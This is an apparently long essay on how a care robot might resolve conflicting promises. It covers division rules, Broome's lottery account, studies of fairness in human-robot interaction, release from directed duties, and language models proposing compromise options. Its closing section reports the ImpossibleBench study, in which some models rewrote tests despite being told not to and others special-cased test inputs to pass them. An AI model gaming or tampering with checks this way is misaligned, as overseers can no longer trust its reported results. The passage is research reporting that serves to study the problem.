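These rules count minutes, not what the minutes achieve. Suppose that Ana's practice is useless if it lasts less than 45 minutes, and Ben's exercises are useless if they last less than 20. Reaching both thresholds takes 65 minutes, so no split of 60 serves both people. Each rule still produces a split:

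| Rule | Ana | Ben | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 37.5 (7.5 too few) | 22.5 | Ben |
| Equal awards | 30 (15 too few) | 30 | Ben |
| Contested garment | 40 (5 too few) | 20 | Ben, just barely |

Under every rule, the robot spends at least half its battery on walking practice that doesn't help Ana. Giving Ben his full 30 minutes and Ana none would leave her no worse off. The proportional and contested-garment splits are worse than that plan because they also shorten Ben's session. If Ben's threshold were 25 minutes instead of 20, neither split would help anyone.

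The rules can also miss a useful split. With 65 minutes of battery, the robot could give Ana 45 and Ben 20. But proportional division gives Ana about 40.6 minutes, equal awards give her 35, and the contested-garment rule gives her 42.5, all below her threshold.

The robot should therefore check the thresholds before it applies a rule. If the two minimums add up to no more than E, it can give each person their minimum and divide only what is left. With 70 minutes, it sets aside 45 for Ana and 20 for Ben, which leaves 5. It still owes Ana 5 minutes and Ben 10, so each can claim the whole remainder. The contested-garment rule splits the remainder equally, so Ana gets 47.5 minutes in total and Ben gets 22.5.

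Real thresholds are rarely this sharp. A physiotherapist who says that Ana needs 45 minutes probably doesn't mean that 44 would be worthless. If the robot treats a rough estimate as an exact minimum, it may cancel a session that would have helped her almost as much as a full one.

Some thresholds limit what an agent may do, rather than marking how much of a resource is needed to do any good. *Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts* describes a view on which moral obligations set a minimum for each value. Below the minimum, an agent may not trade the value for anything else, but above it, trade-offs may be acceptable. For example, the care robot might have to keep 5 minutes of battery in reserve for emergencies. It should then divide only the other 55 minutes between Ana and Ben, even if they want the reserve too.

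### Broome on claims and lotteries

When the thresholds rule out every split of the battery's charge, the robot can give a session to only one person. The philosopher John Broome's influential account of fairness covers both this case and the case where the robot can divide the charge.

In Broome's account, a claim is a reason, owed to a person, to give that person something. Ana has a claim to walking practice because the robot promised it to her. Her session would also be good publicity for the care home, which is a reason to hold it but gives her no claim. Fairness requires the agent to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength.

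One claim can be larger than another without being stronger. The robot promised Ana more minutes than Ben, but the two promises may be equally binding. If they are, the natural reading is that the robot should satisfy both to the same degree by giving each person three quarters of the minutes it promised them, as in proportional division. If Ana needs the practice to go home tomorrow, her claim may be stronger, in which case she should get a larger fraction of her promised minutes than Ben gets of his.

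Fairness in this sense depends only on how people are treated relative to one another. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as writing that people with equal claims who all get the same amount have been treated with "perfect fairness", even if they get very little or nothing. A robot that stayed on its dock all afternoon, helping neither Ana nor Ben, would therefore be perfectly fair to them. Broome doesn't conclude that agents should leave claims unsatisfied, but if an agent ought to satisfy them, the reason has to be something other than fairness.

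Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, argues that this view is too narrow and that it is problematic to deny that fairness itself requires satisfying claims. Ana has a complaint if the robot ignores her, even if it ignores Ben too. But it makes little difference to the robot whether her complaint is about unfairness or a broken promise. On either view, the robot has a reason to satisfy the claims and a reason not to favour one person without justification.

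Broome's argument for lotteries starts from the case where the good can't be divided:

1. Ana and Ben both have a claim to the only session.
2. Fairness requires the robot to satisfy their claims in proportion to their strength, but it can't give out parts of the session.
3. It can give each of them a chance of getting the session, and a chance is a kind of substitute for the good itself.
4. So the fair thing to do is to hold a lottery in which each person's chance matches the strength of their claim.

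If the claims are equally strong, the robot should toss a coin. If their strengths are in the ratio 5 to 3, Ana should have a 5/8 chance and Ben a 3/8 chance. Always choosing the stronger claim would be simpler, but then Ben's claim would have no effect on the outcome, even though it is only a little weaker.

The lottery's obvious drawback is that Ben wins three times in eight, although Ana has the stronger claim. A utilitarian would give her the session every time if that did the most good. Broome can agree in some cases, because he thinks other considerations may outweigh fairness. If Ana had fallen and needed help, the robot shouldn't hold a lottery to decide whether to pick her up or start Ben's exercises.

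Critics also object that the right chances are almost impossible to calculate, and conclude that fairness can't require proportional satisfaction. This seems too strong, since courts award damages for pain without an exact way to measure it, and nobody infers that victims should get nothing. Still, a robot needs numbers to run a lottery. If its designers used odds of 5 to 3 because the promises were for 50 and 30 minutes, they would be using the size of the claims as a stand-in for their strength.

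Another dispute is about how much a fair chance matters. Broome thinks the fairness of a lottery can sometimes outweigh the fairness of the outcome. A rival view puts the outcome first, so a lottery matters only when the possible outcomes are equally fair. Suppose the robot could either give both people shortened but useful sessions, somewhat unequally, or toss a coin for one full session. On the rival view, it should share the battery because that outcome is fairer, while on Broome's view it has to weigh the fairer outcome against the fairness of equal chances. The rival view is probably closer to what most people who want their exercises today would accept.

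Wu (2022), in *Fairness as comparative desert*, identifies several problems in Broome's theory but defends its central principle that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Wu also argues that this principle fits the idea that fairness depends on what people deserve compared with one another.

### How people judge compromises

Most experiments on moral dilemmas offer only two answers, so they can't show whether people would prefer something in between. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents a dilemma designed to allow intermediate answers.

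Country A is certain to win a war against country B, but it can choose how. If it fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die, but almost no civilians will. If it bombs country B until 4 million civilians are dead, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also combine the two, sparing about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. The rulers of B started the war against the will of their people, and both armies conscripted their soldiers.

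Participants chose among five combinations, with the numbers rounded to the nearest million:

| Soldiers who die | Civilians who die |
|---|---|
| 6 million | 0 |
| 5 million | 1 million |
| 3 million | 2 million |
| 2 million | 3 million |
| 0 | 4 million |

The top row follows the rule against harming bystanders, and the bottom row minimises total deaths. The three rows in between are compromises.

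Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults through Amazon's crowdwork platform, Mechanical Turk. Each participant answered 21 versions of the dilemma with different numbers, then answered the same 21 again with a change in who had supported the war. In six versions, participants could choose only between the two extreme answers. In the other 15, they could also choose something in between.

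Overall, 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once. The share was 64% when neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, 57% when the civilians had supported it, and 47% when the soldiers had volunteered. Participants who compromised chose an intermediate option in 58% of the cases that offered one.

Participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers, and a smaller share when the soldiers had volunteered. Guzmán and colleagues also tested whether each person's answers were consistent. Roughly, someone who picks option x when y is available shouldn't later pick y when x is available. Simulated participants who answered at random broke this kind of rule a median of 61 times. Among the real participants who compromised in the baseline version, 59% never broke it.

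This is good evidence that many people weigh two moral considerations against each other rather than simply obeying whichever feels stronger. It counts against the idea that a prohibition on harming bystanders works like an alarm that can't be weighed against anything else. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose theory Guzmán and colleagues were criticising, replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that the theory still can't explain why the compromises were so consistent. Both sides were arguing about how the mind produces such judgments, not about which are correct.

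The participants' compromises were not necessarily right. The instructions asked what they *felt* was morally right, and a feeling that many people share can be mistaken. Killing 2 million civilians is a war crime even if it saves 3 million soldiers. Consistent choices can also be wrong, because someone who gives no weight to civilian lives will choose the bottom row every time without contradicting herself.

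The war dilemma also differs from the robot's problem because the duty not to kill civilians is a prohibition, which can't be partly fulfilled the way a promise to spend a certain number of minutes on a task can. The study therefore gives a designer some reason to expect people to accept intermediate solutions, but no reason to treat a prohibition as something that can be divided like battery charge.

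### Robots that divide their help

*The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how people react when a physical robot divides a resource. In a version of the video game Space Invaders, the robot controlled an extra spaceship and could help the player on either side of the screen.

In the first experiment, 40 people each competed against a robot called Shutter while a second robot, Nao, helped both sides. Each person played one round in which Nao divided its help equally, one in which it favoured one player during the first minute, and one in which it favoured that player during the second. Afterwards, participants watched a video of each round and rated how fair Nao's support had been at three points, on a scale from 1 to 5:

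| Nao's help | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased in the first minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 |
| Biased in the second minute | 2.82 | 3.25 | 1.82 |

Ratings fell sharply once the help became biased. When Nao went back to helping equally, they rose only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that if the care robot seems to neglect Ben today, treating him equally tomorrow may not quickly repair that impression. But each round lasted only two minutes, so the experiment can't show how people would feel after a week.

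In the second experiment, 72 people played in pairs, each with their own target score and a $2 bonus for reaching it. Shutter now did the helping, and it announced its policy in advance and explained each switch. Players gave an average fairness rating of 2.87 to biased policies, under which Shutter helped one player for 50 seconds of every minute, and 3.71 to unbiased ones. The gap was widest at the end of the game among people who had expected unbiased help. They rated biased policies 2.11 and unbiased ones 3.85. Among people who had expected bias, the difference was smaller and not significant.

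Expectations therefore seem to matter, so the care robot has a reason to tell Ana and Ben, before it starts, how it will divide its battery. Announcing an unfair plan wouldn't justify it, though. People who expected bias still rated a biased robot only 2.66, and the person given the smaller share of the battery would still get less exercise.

The unbiased policies in that experiment included alternating between the players and helping whoever was behind. The researchers analysed them together, so we can't tell from the averages which one people thought fairer. The biased policies also had no justification, whereas the care robot has a reason to give Ana more time because it promised her more. To find out whether people prefer 37.5 and 22.5, 30 and 30, or 40 and 20, an experiment would have to make people unequal promises and try each split.

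*The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier online study in which 116 pairs of people played Tetris for a joint score. An algorithm decided who placed each block. In some pairs each player got half the blocks, and in the others one player got 90% and the other 10%. The researchers told some pairs that a person was deciding and others that an AI system was.

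Players who got 10% of the blocks rated the distribution's fairness at 2.81 out of 5, compared with 3.66 for those with an equal share and 3.84 for those with 90%. The players with 10% also felt less close to their partner than those with equal shares did. Whether players thought the allocator was human made no significant difference to the fairness ratings. Players with 90% apparently thought the split was fair, so the care robot shouldn't take Ana's satisfaction as evidence that it has been fair to Ben.

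Pairs given unequal shares of the blocks scored higher on average, with 896 points against 548, but it is unclear how much of this difference was due to the unequal division. Among pairs who believed that an AI was allocating the blocks, the estimated advantage was 194 points with a standard error of 175, so it could easily be due to chance. Still, equal turns could plausibly lower scores in a game like Tetris, because two players may follow strategies that get in each other's way.

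Unequal help can affect how people treat each other, as well as how they treat the robot. Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018), in *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, introduced a building task for studying how a robot distributes resources within a group. Claure (2024), in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, reports that in experiments with this task and the Tetris game, unfair allocation could cause tension between team members, and people who got more from the machine felt empowered over their teammates. In a care home, where Ana and Ben may eat lunch at the same table, these effects could matter more than a few minutes of exercise.

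A robot that divides something repeatedly can be fair over time without being fair on every occasion. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for a robot that learns how skilled its teammates are by giving each of them resources and observing how well they do. Without a constraint, such an algorithm would eventually give nearly everything to the best performer, so this one must select each person at a certain minimum rate. In a large user study, the fairness of the distribution significantly affected how much people trusted the system.

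The care robot could use a similar minimum if its battery ran so short every day that it could serve only one person. A minimum of one day in three would guarantee Ben some sessions even if Ana always benefited more. But the minimum wouldn't excuse the robot for missing today's session, because it promised Ben exercises this afternoon, not a fair share of sessions over the month.

A split based on minutes and skill also leaves out what people want. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) found that measures of fairness based on people's abilities and preferences may not match how fair an allocation feels to the person receiving it. The paper proposed a new measure and an algorithm that balances fairness with efficiency. Preferences could change which split the care robot should choose. If Ben would rather have 20 minutes before lunch than 30 just before bed, the equal awards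 rule could give him his full session at a time he doesn't want.

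## Asking for release, sharing the task, or revising a duty

The care robot can ask Ben which session he would prefer. It can also make requests that change the problem more, such as asking Ben for permission to give him less than it promised, asking a nurse to lead his exercises, or asking the care home's manager to change a rule. A planner can include these requests among its actions, but the people it asks decide whether to agree.

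### Duties owed to a particular person

The formula Oψ, for the robot's duty to give Ben his session, leaves out Ben's special position. The robot owes the session *to Ben*, so he can complain if he misses it, and he can also let the robot off. Philosophers call this a directed duty. If O(Ben)ψ means "the robot owes it to Ben that ψ", the robot's conflict becomes

O(Ana)φ ∧ O(Ben)ψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

If Ben releases the robot from its duty to him, O(Ben)ψ disappears. If a nurse takes over his exercises, φ and ψ can both be done. If the manager changes a rule, any duty that came from the rule changes too.

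Directed duties also make agglomeration look less natural. The robot owes one session to Ana and the other to Ben, but it owes both sessions to no one, except perhaps the care home.

The logicians Stef Frijters and Thijs De Coninck (2020) study conflicts between directed duties in *The Manchester Twins*. The title refers to conjoined twins born in Manchester in 2000, whom the English courts called Jodie and Mary. Doctors expected both to die within months unless they were separated. The operation would probably save Jodie, but Mary would certainly die. The doctors had a duty of care to each twin, and neither baby could release them from it. The parents refused consent, so the hospital went to court. The judges allowed the operation, in which Mary died and Jodie survived.

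De Kenessey (2019) argues that owing someone an action does not imply that they have a right to it, or vice versa, at least in the usual sense of "right", although some philosophers think the two are the same. A designer who wants to know who can release a robot from a duty should therefore record this separately for each duty, rather than infer it from a list of people's rights.

### What a person can waive

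Ben doesn't have to give up his whole session. The robot is 20 minutes short, so if Ana gives up x minutes and Ben gives up y, the conflict is over once

x + y ≥ 20

Suppose Ana and Ben each give up 10 minutes, so Ana gets 40 minutes and Ben gets 20, the same split as under the contested-garment rule. Imposing this split would be a compromise that breaks two promises, but if Ana and Ben both agree to it, the robot breaks neither promise and the split counts as a reframing.

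Release works because people have authority over what concerns only themselves. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) quotes Kant's view that someone who makes arrangements for another person may wrong him, but nobody wrongs himself by what he decides for himself. This also limits release, so Ben can waive his own session but not Ana's. He can't waive the rule that keeps the fire exits clear, since it protects everyone in the building. He may not even be able to waive a rule that two staff members must be present when the robot lifts him, because the staff could get hurt too.

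Whether people can waive very serious duties owed only to them is less clear. *Rightful Machines* discusses a well-known case in which you could stop a runaway trolley from killing five people by pushing a large man off a footbridge. An earlier version of the paper, *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, tentatively suggests that you might be allowed to push him if he consented first. Most legal systems, however, don't accept consent as a defence to killing. Designers should decide which duties a person can waive before the robot starts asking to be released from them, or it may ask for a release that nobody should grant.

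Even when Ben can waive a duty, his silence doesn't waive it. Suppose the robot messages his tablet to ask if it can move his exercises to tomorrow, and he doesn't reply. He may be happy with the change, but he may also be asleep or not know that he can refuse. If he has agreed to nine earlier postponements, the robot can reasonably predict that he'll agree to a tenth. It can use that prediction to decide whether to ask, but not as a substitute for his agreement. A robot that treated silence as consent would also have a reason to send its requests when people were least likely to see them.

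### Handing over part of the task

A nurse can keep the robot's promise by leading the exercises if the robot promised only that Ben would get 30 minutes of them. If the robot promised to lead them itself, perhaps because Ben is embarrassed to exercise in front of staff, it needs Ben's agreement as well as the nurse's.

The nurse doesn't have to cover a whole session either. The robot could give Ben his 30 minutes and walk with Ana for 30, and the nurse could walk with Ana for the last 20. This takes 10 minutes less of the nurse's time than leading Ben's exercises. It is also safer if an alarm calls her away, because Ana will already have had 30 minutes of practice. If the robot had spent 50 minutes with Ana and left Ben to the nurse, it would have only 10 minutes of battery left for him when she was called away.

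After the nurse says yes, the robot still has a duty to tell her what she needs to know, such as that Ben's left knee is sore, and to check that the session took place.

### A delivery robot at a lift

A small survey gives some evidence about when people want a robot to ask. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), by the roboticist AJung Moon, describes a pilot study by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank she co-founded. A robot carrying mail needs a lift, but a person is already inside or waiting for it, and the two can't ride together. The robot could do one of four things:

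- let the person go first and take the next lift
- stand by the lift and do nothing
- say that it has urgent mail, ask the person to get out, and take the lift
- say that it is on an urgent mission and ask whether the person is in a hurry

Eight people ranked these actions in twelve scenarios. The scenarios covered every combination of three factors: whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was inside the lift or waiting, and whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair.

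When the mail was urgent, the respondents ranked asking first and doing nothing last, whoever the person was. When it wasn't urgent, they ranked yielding first and refusing to yield last. The researchers used these rankings to train a PR2, a two-armed research robot. Its learning algorithm tried different actions in each scenario until it consistently chose the one the respondents ranked first. That action earned the largest reward, and the one they ranked last brought the largest penalty.

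Eight people are far too few to show what the public thinks. As Robohub words them, the options also favour yielding when the mail isn't urgent, because a robot that asked the person to leave or started a dialogue would have to lie about its mission. The result for urgent mail is more informative. A robot can't see whether someone is in a hurry, so it makes sense to ask before deciding who goes first. But the robot still needs a way to decide if the person is in a hurry too, and the survey had no follow-up question about that.

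The person at the lift is also not the person waiting for the mail. Each can release the robot only from its duty to them, so the person at the lift can give up her turn and the recipient can agree to wait for the mail. The robot could usefully ask either of them, but the survey covers only one.

Somebody could also revise the rule against sharing the elevator. In the Open Roboethics initiative's *If a robot can’t share the elevator, should it yield?*, the robot can't ride with a person for safety reasons. If engineers found that sharing was safe when the robot locked its arms and stood in a corner, the building's managers could allow that, and nobody would have to wait.

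### When someone refuses her medicine

Sometimes a person wants to release a robot from a duty and the robot's designers don't want it to accept. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, imagine a care robot whose user refuses her medicine. They analyse the case with a "decision ladder", a diagram that runs up one side from noticing a problem to understanding it, and down the other from choosing a goal to carrying it out:

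1. A timer goes off, and the robot tells the user that it is time for her medicine.
2. She refuses. The robot detects a conflict between respecting her autonomy and preventing harm to her.
3. The robot checks whether the medicine is critical to her health and how urgently she needs it.
4. At the top of the ladder, people decide which goal takes priority in a case of this kind.
5. The robot comes down the other side by following the rule that matches their decision.

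Townsend and colleagues write the rules in the form "when A then B unless C". They call the "unless" part a defeater, since it defeats the default. In their example, two defaults and two defeaters cover four situations:

| Situation | Example | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Asthma inhaler | Gives the medicine and calls support immediately |
| Critical, lower urgency | Antibiotic | Waits two hours, then gives the medicine and calls support |
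| Not critical | Vitamin | Doesn't give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical, ten refusals in a row | Vitamin | Calls support and restarts the count |

People make the moral choice in advance and the robot carries it out, so they don't settle the conflict in conversation, despite the paper's title. Townsend and colleagues want health workers, carers and patients to make these choices, and suggest that they choose as if they didn't know which of these positions they would occupy. A nurse would then choose a rule knowing that she might turn out to be the patient. But Townsend and colleagues leave the collection of these people's views to future work, so nobody has yet tested whether such a group would agree on the four rules.

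The paper also translates the rules into a formal language called SLEEC, which changes their meaning. The written rules make the robot wait two hours before giving an antibiotic, but the SLEEC rules require it to give the antibiotic within two hours, so it could do so after five minutes. The written delay also applies when the urgency is moderate or low, but the SLEEC delay applies only when it is low, so a medicine of moderate urgency has a deadline of one minute. These errors are easy to fix, but a patient who approved the written rules would not have approved what the robot does. People should check the robot's behaviour in sample cases as well as the wording of the rules.

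A larger problem is that the robot gives critical medicine to someone who has refused it. In many legal systems, an adult who understands her situation can refuse even life-saving treatment. If this user understands her situation, her refusal arguably releases the robot from its duty to give her the medicine, which leaves no conflict to resolve. Her refusal may not release the robot if she is confused. The four rules don't distinguish these cases, although Townsend and colleagues note that a real robot might have to assess a user's emotional or cognitive state. They don't claim that the choices in their example are morally correct.

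The robot also never asks why she is refusing. She may feel sick, or remember taking the dose an hour ago. The robot has two hours to find out in the antibiotic case, and she may take it willingly after lunch. That would protect both her health and her autonomy without anyone having to rank them.

### Wright's proposal to revise the duties

Wright thinks that a private group has no authority to settle a conflict between legal duties. Following Kant, Wright separates duties of right, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue, which they may not. The argument runs roughly as follows:

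1. The law may force people to do only what everyone could consent to.
2. Nobody could consent to a system that enforces both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, because officials would be using force arbitrarily.
3. Enforceable duties therefore have to be consistent.
4. People are equals, so none of them may decide on their own what everyone's duties are.
5. When enforceable duties conflict, a public authority, such as a legislature or court, must specify them more precisely until they no longer do.

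On this view, lawmakers ought to make the law consistent, though the law as it stands may not be. Wright gives the example of a town that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases. A local agency then puts up a stop sign in front of a base. A driver who knows about the sign in advance can take another street and obey both laws, but a driver who has already reached it will break one of them. The town can remove the conflict by moving the sign or adding an exception to one of the laws.

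Townsend and colleagues' "unless" clauses are one way to write such an exception. Wright accepts that logics with defaults and exceptions can work but thinks that belief revision, the branch of logic that studies how to change a set of statements while keeping it consistent, may be better. The town would replace its old rule with "no stopping in front of a military base, except at a stop sign". Wright likes that this makes each change to the law explicit, whereas a system of defaults can keep two clashing rules and store the ranking between them separately. But logic alone doesn't determine which law the town should change, since "stop at stop signs, except in front of a military base" would be just as consistent.

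### Who revises the care robot's duties

Wright's argument may not cover the care robot's promises. Wright notes that a promise creates a legal duty only if it meets the public conditions for a contract. Suppose the care home's contract with Ben guarantees his exercises, while Ana's walking practice was a friendly offer. Wright gives legal duties priority over ethical ones, so the robot should help Ben, even if Ana needs her session more. If neither promise is part of a contract, the demand for consistency doesn't apply, and the robot has to talk to Ana and Ben again.

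Revision is more useful for the rules around the promises. Perhaps the robot can't recharge because the home reserves the corridor charger for staff equipment. Neither Ana nor Ben can waive that rule, but the manager can, possibly in a two-minute phone call. She can't change the battery's capacity, but she could require the robot to check its charge before it promises a session.

Courts and legislatures are too slow to help an agent that is already in a conflict, such as the driver at the stop sign, who has only a few seconds. Wright recognises that the law will sometimes be unclear. For a trolley driver who must kill either one person or five, *Rightful Machines* falls back on violating as few rights as possible. In the earlier version, the driver may instead legally resolve the conflict either way if no law settles the matter.

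*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* also describes a self-driving car that can't brake in time for five people who are illegally crossing a motorway. It can either hit them or swerve and kill a motorcyclist. Where manufacturers must pay for deaths regardless of fault, Wright expects them to program the car to swerve, since one death costs them less than five. Where they owe nothing to victims who were at fault, Wright expects them to program it to drive on. Wright regards both laws as legitimate. But lawmakers wrote them to decide who pays after an accident, and may never have considered whom a car should hit. If manufacturers use a compensation rule to decide that, they make a decision that Wright wanted to leave to a public authority.

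Public revision therefore works best between conflicts. A robot could record each clash between rules and report it to whoever has the authority to revise the rules, so that the next robot has a consistent rule to follow.

### The costs of asking

The robot's options shrink while it waits for an answer. Suppose it has 60 minutes of battery left when it messages Ben and starts walking with Ana. If Ben refuses by minute 30, the robot can walk with Ana for 30 minutes and still give him his full 30-minute session. If he refuses at minute 45, he can get only 15 minutes. The robot therefore needs an answer by minute 30, and if it hears nothing by then, it should assume that Ben still wants his session.

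Asking also puts pressure on people. Ben depends on the robot for tomorrow's exercises as well as today's, and may worry that refusing will count against him. If the robot tells him that Ana will miss her practice unless he agrees, he may feel to blame for a shortage the robot caused. The tone of the request probably matters too. In an online study with 335 participants (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2024), a delivery robot at a lift asked for priority with either an appeal or a command, then either went in first or let the person go first. A robot that would go in first whatever the answer isn't really asking for release, however polite its appeal. The care robot should tell Ben that he can refuse and what it will do if he does.

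The most agreeable people are likely to bear more of this burden. If Ben usually says yes and Ana usually says no, a robot that learns whom to ask will keep asking Ben, and he could agree to give up a session every week. The robot should keep track of who has given way before. How often it asks also matters. A hotel guest may not mind one request from a delivery robot, but someone who works in the building could get several a day.

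Answering a robot's requests takes staff time. Townsend and colleagues hope that care robots will relieve an overstretched health sector, yet three of their four rules end in a call for support. The person called may also have less information about the situation than the robot has. If the robot asks a busy nurse, "Ana or Ben?", she becomes responsible for a choice without knowing about the battery, the charger or the plans the robot has already ruled out. It would do better to give her the two or three workable plans, recommend one, and tell her when it needs an answer.

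Ben needs information too. He might gladly give up his exercises if he knew that Ana needed the practice to go home tomorrow, but her discharge is private. The robot can tell him that another resident needs the time. It has to ask Ana before telling him more.

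## Language models as a source of third options

A language model may suggest actions that the designers left out of the planner's model, such as asking Ben for a release or calling a nurse.

Suppose the care robot describes its conflict to a language model, which suggests that Ben do his exercises in the same room while Ana practises walking. Thirty minutes with both of them and 20 more with Ana alone would use 50 minutes of battery. The robot would keep both promises without a charger, a nurse or a new appointment. A planner that treats the sessions as separate blocks would never find this plan.

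The plan may also be impossible. The robot might need both arms to steady Ana, or Ben might refuse to exercise in front of her. The language model has only the description it received, which includes neither fact. The robot therefore has to treat each suggestion as a hypothesis, much as the household planner HUME does, and test it as it would any other third option.

A language model used this way must be able to propose good options when asked, and to detect and report a conflict that nobody has pointed out. Researchers have mostly tested these two abilities separately.

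### 307 dilemmas with two added options

Choi and colleagues tested the first ability with a collection of dilemmas called MoralAltDataset. In the 156 "Advisor" dilemmas, which GPT-5 wrote from summaries of film plots, a person faces the choice. In the other 151, the "Agent" dilemmas, an AI system does. Each dilemma has two original options, plus a compromise and a reframed alternative of roughly 25 words or fewer. Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers discarded unsuitable ones.

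The care robot's best plan, "Serve Ben, recharge, then serve Ana", fits neither category under the instructions for writing these options. A compromise had to state a trade-off rule, and the plan has no trade-off. The models' instructions also ruled out "sequencing" the original two options as a reframed alternative, and the plan is a sequence. The dataset mostly tests whether a writer can devise a compromise or reframe the conflict, which is easier than finding a plan that fully satisfies both duties.

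### Which options people and models chose

Five people judged each dilemma, choosing the most appropriate of the four options. Fifteen language models judged the same dilemmas, with the options shuffled and the question worded in five ways. The table shows how often each group chose an added option:

| Option chosen | People | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written compromise | 34.8% | 25.9% |
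| Human-written reframing | 25.6% | 15.0% |
| **Either human-written option** | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5's compromise | 37.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5's reframing | 24.5% | 29.9% |
| **Either of GPT-5's options** | 62.2% | 82.0% |

Two of the four options were additions, so a judge choosing at random would pick an addition half the time. People picked one somewhat more often than chance, and who had written the options made almost no difference. The models picked human-written additions less often than chance and GPT-5's additions far more often.

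GPT-5's rate rose from 45.1% for human-written options to 90.2% for its own. A preference for its own work does not fully explain this rise, because the other models showed a gap too, ranging from 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to almost 52 for Qwen 3.5 122B.

The gap could come from differences between the dilemmas rather than from a preference among language models for text written by language models. Humans wrote the added options for one set of dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for another, and no dilemma had both. The sets differ in content. For example, film-based dilemmas make up 57% of the GPT-5 set and 46% of the human-written one. Choi and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive rather than causal. To find the cause, they would need human-written and GPT-5-written options for the same dilemmas, and would have to randomly assign which pair each judge saw.

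The results from people count against the explanation that GPT-5's set simply contained better added options, because people should then have chosen those options more often too. But people and models may respond to different features, such as how specific an option sounds.

A robot may use one language model to propose plans and another to approve them. If models favour model-written proposals, the second model is a weaker check than it appears. The robot's designers could test for this by giving the second model good and bad plans written by people and by models, then comparing its mistakes on each group.

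The wording of the question also affected the models' choices. The standard question asked for an ethical, feasible option that helped resolve the conflict, which favours third options. When Choi and colleagues used a neutral question instead, all 12 models they retested chose the additions less often. GPT-4o's rate fell from 56.0% to 46.3%, and GPT-5's from 66.1% to 61.6%.

People and models rarely chose either addition in the Advisor dilemmas about safety and security. Choi and colleagues suggest that judges want a more decisive response when someone's safety is at stake. The dataset has relatively few such dilemmas, but the result fits the argument for helping Ana first if she has fallen.

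Models and people may also look for different things in a third option. Choi and colleagues used a language model to label the values behind each choice. In the Advisor dilemmas, adding the two extra options reduced the share of values labelled "freedom", which includes respect for people's own choices. The share fell by less than 1 percentage point for people, but by between 4 and 8 points for the seven models. A model with this tendency might prefer a plan that manages Ben to one that asks him.

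### How good the proposals were

Choi and colleagues also had 13 models write their own compromises and reframings for the 164 dilemmas that already had human-written ones. They evaluated three of these models in detail. In a set of 100 cases, online raters compared the proposals in pairs, and each source's win rate is the average share of comparisons it won:

| Source | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframing, overall | Reframing, feasibility |
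|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

Raters clearly preferred the models' proposals overall. GPT-5 ranked first for both compromises and reframings, but its compromises trailed those of both other models on feasibility. Raters far preferred its reframings to the human-written ones, but the two won on feasibility almost exactly as often. A rater can admire a proposal for changing the terms of a dilemma while doubting that anyone could carry it out, but a robot with 60 minutes of battery first needs a proposal to be feasible.

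Trained evaluators who scored the proposals against checklists found a similar pattern. GPT-5's compromises scored 88.5 out of 100 for having a sound way to handle the trade-off, while people's scored 57.8. The scores were much closer for respecting the scenario's limits of time, law and resources, at 85.3 for GPT-5 and 80.0 for people.

The human writers also worked under conditions that probably lowered their scores. Each session aimed for at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, which left about 8 minutes to read each dilemma and write two proposals. The writers needed only enough English to complete the task, while the online raters were native speakers who may have preferred the models' smoother prose. The models outscored educated people who were short of time, but a physiotherapist who had worked with Ana and Ben for months would be much harder to outscore.

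The raters judged the proposals only as text, and nobody carried them out. Choi and colleagues warn that high scores don't demonstrate effective moral problem solving. A proposal such as "ask a volunteer to lead Ben's exercises" can look feasible even if the building has no volunteers. Models newer than GPT-5, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, may well write better proposals, but the robot would still have to find out whether a volunteer is there.

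### Tests that contradict the instructions

A model that can write a good third option on request may still hide a conflict in its own work. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied this with programming tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. A programmer usually gets a specification, which describes what the code should do, and tests, which check whether it does. The researchers changed the tests until they contradicted the specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to answer that 7 is not prime.

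Each task had two versions. The "one-off" version changed the expected answer in a single test. The "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one, so that f(2), for example, had to equal both 4 and 5. No search can find an honest program that passes both tests, so this is a genuine logical dilemma.

Yet the models had an acceptable option in the main experiments, where the researchers had instructed them to follow the specification and, if a test was wrong, to stop and explain why. A model could pass the tests only by violating the specification or tampering with the tests, so Zhong and colleagues counted every pass as cheating. Some models rewrote the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that handled whatever the tests checked as a special case.

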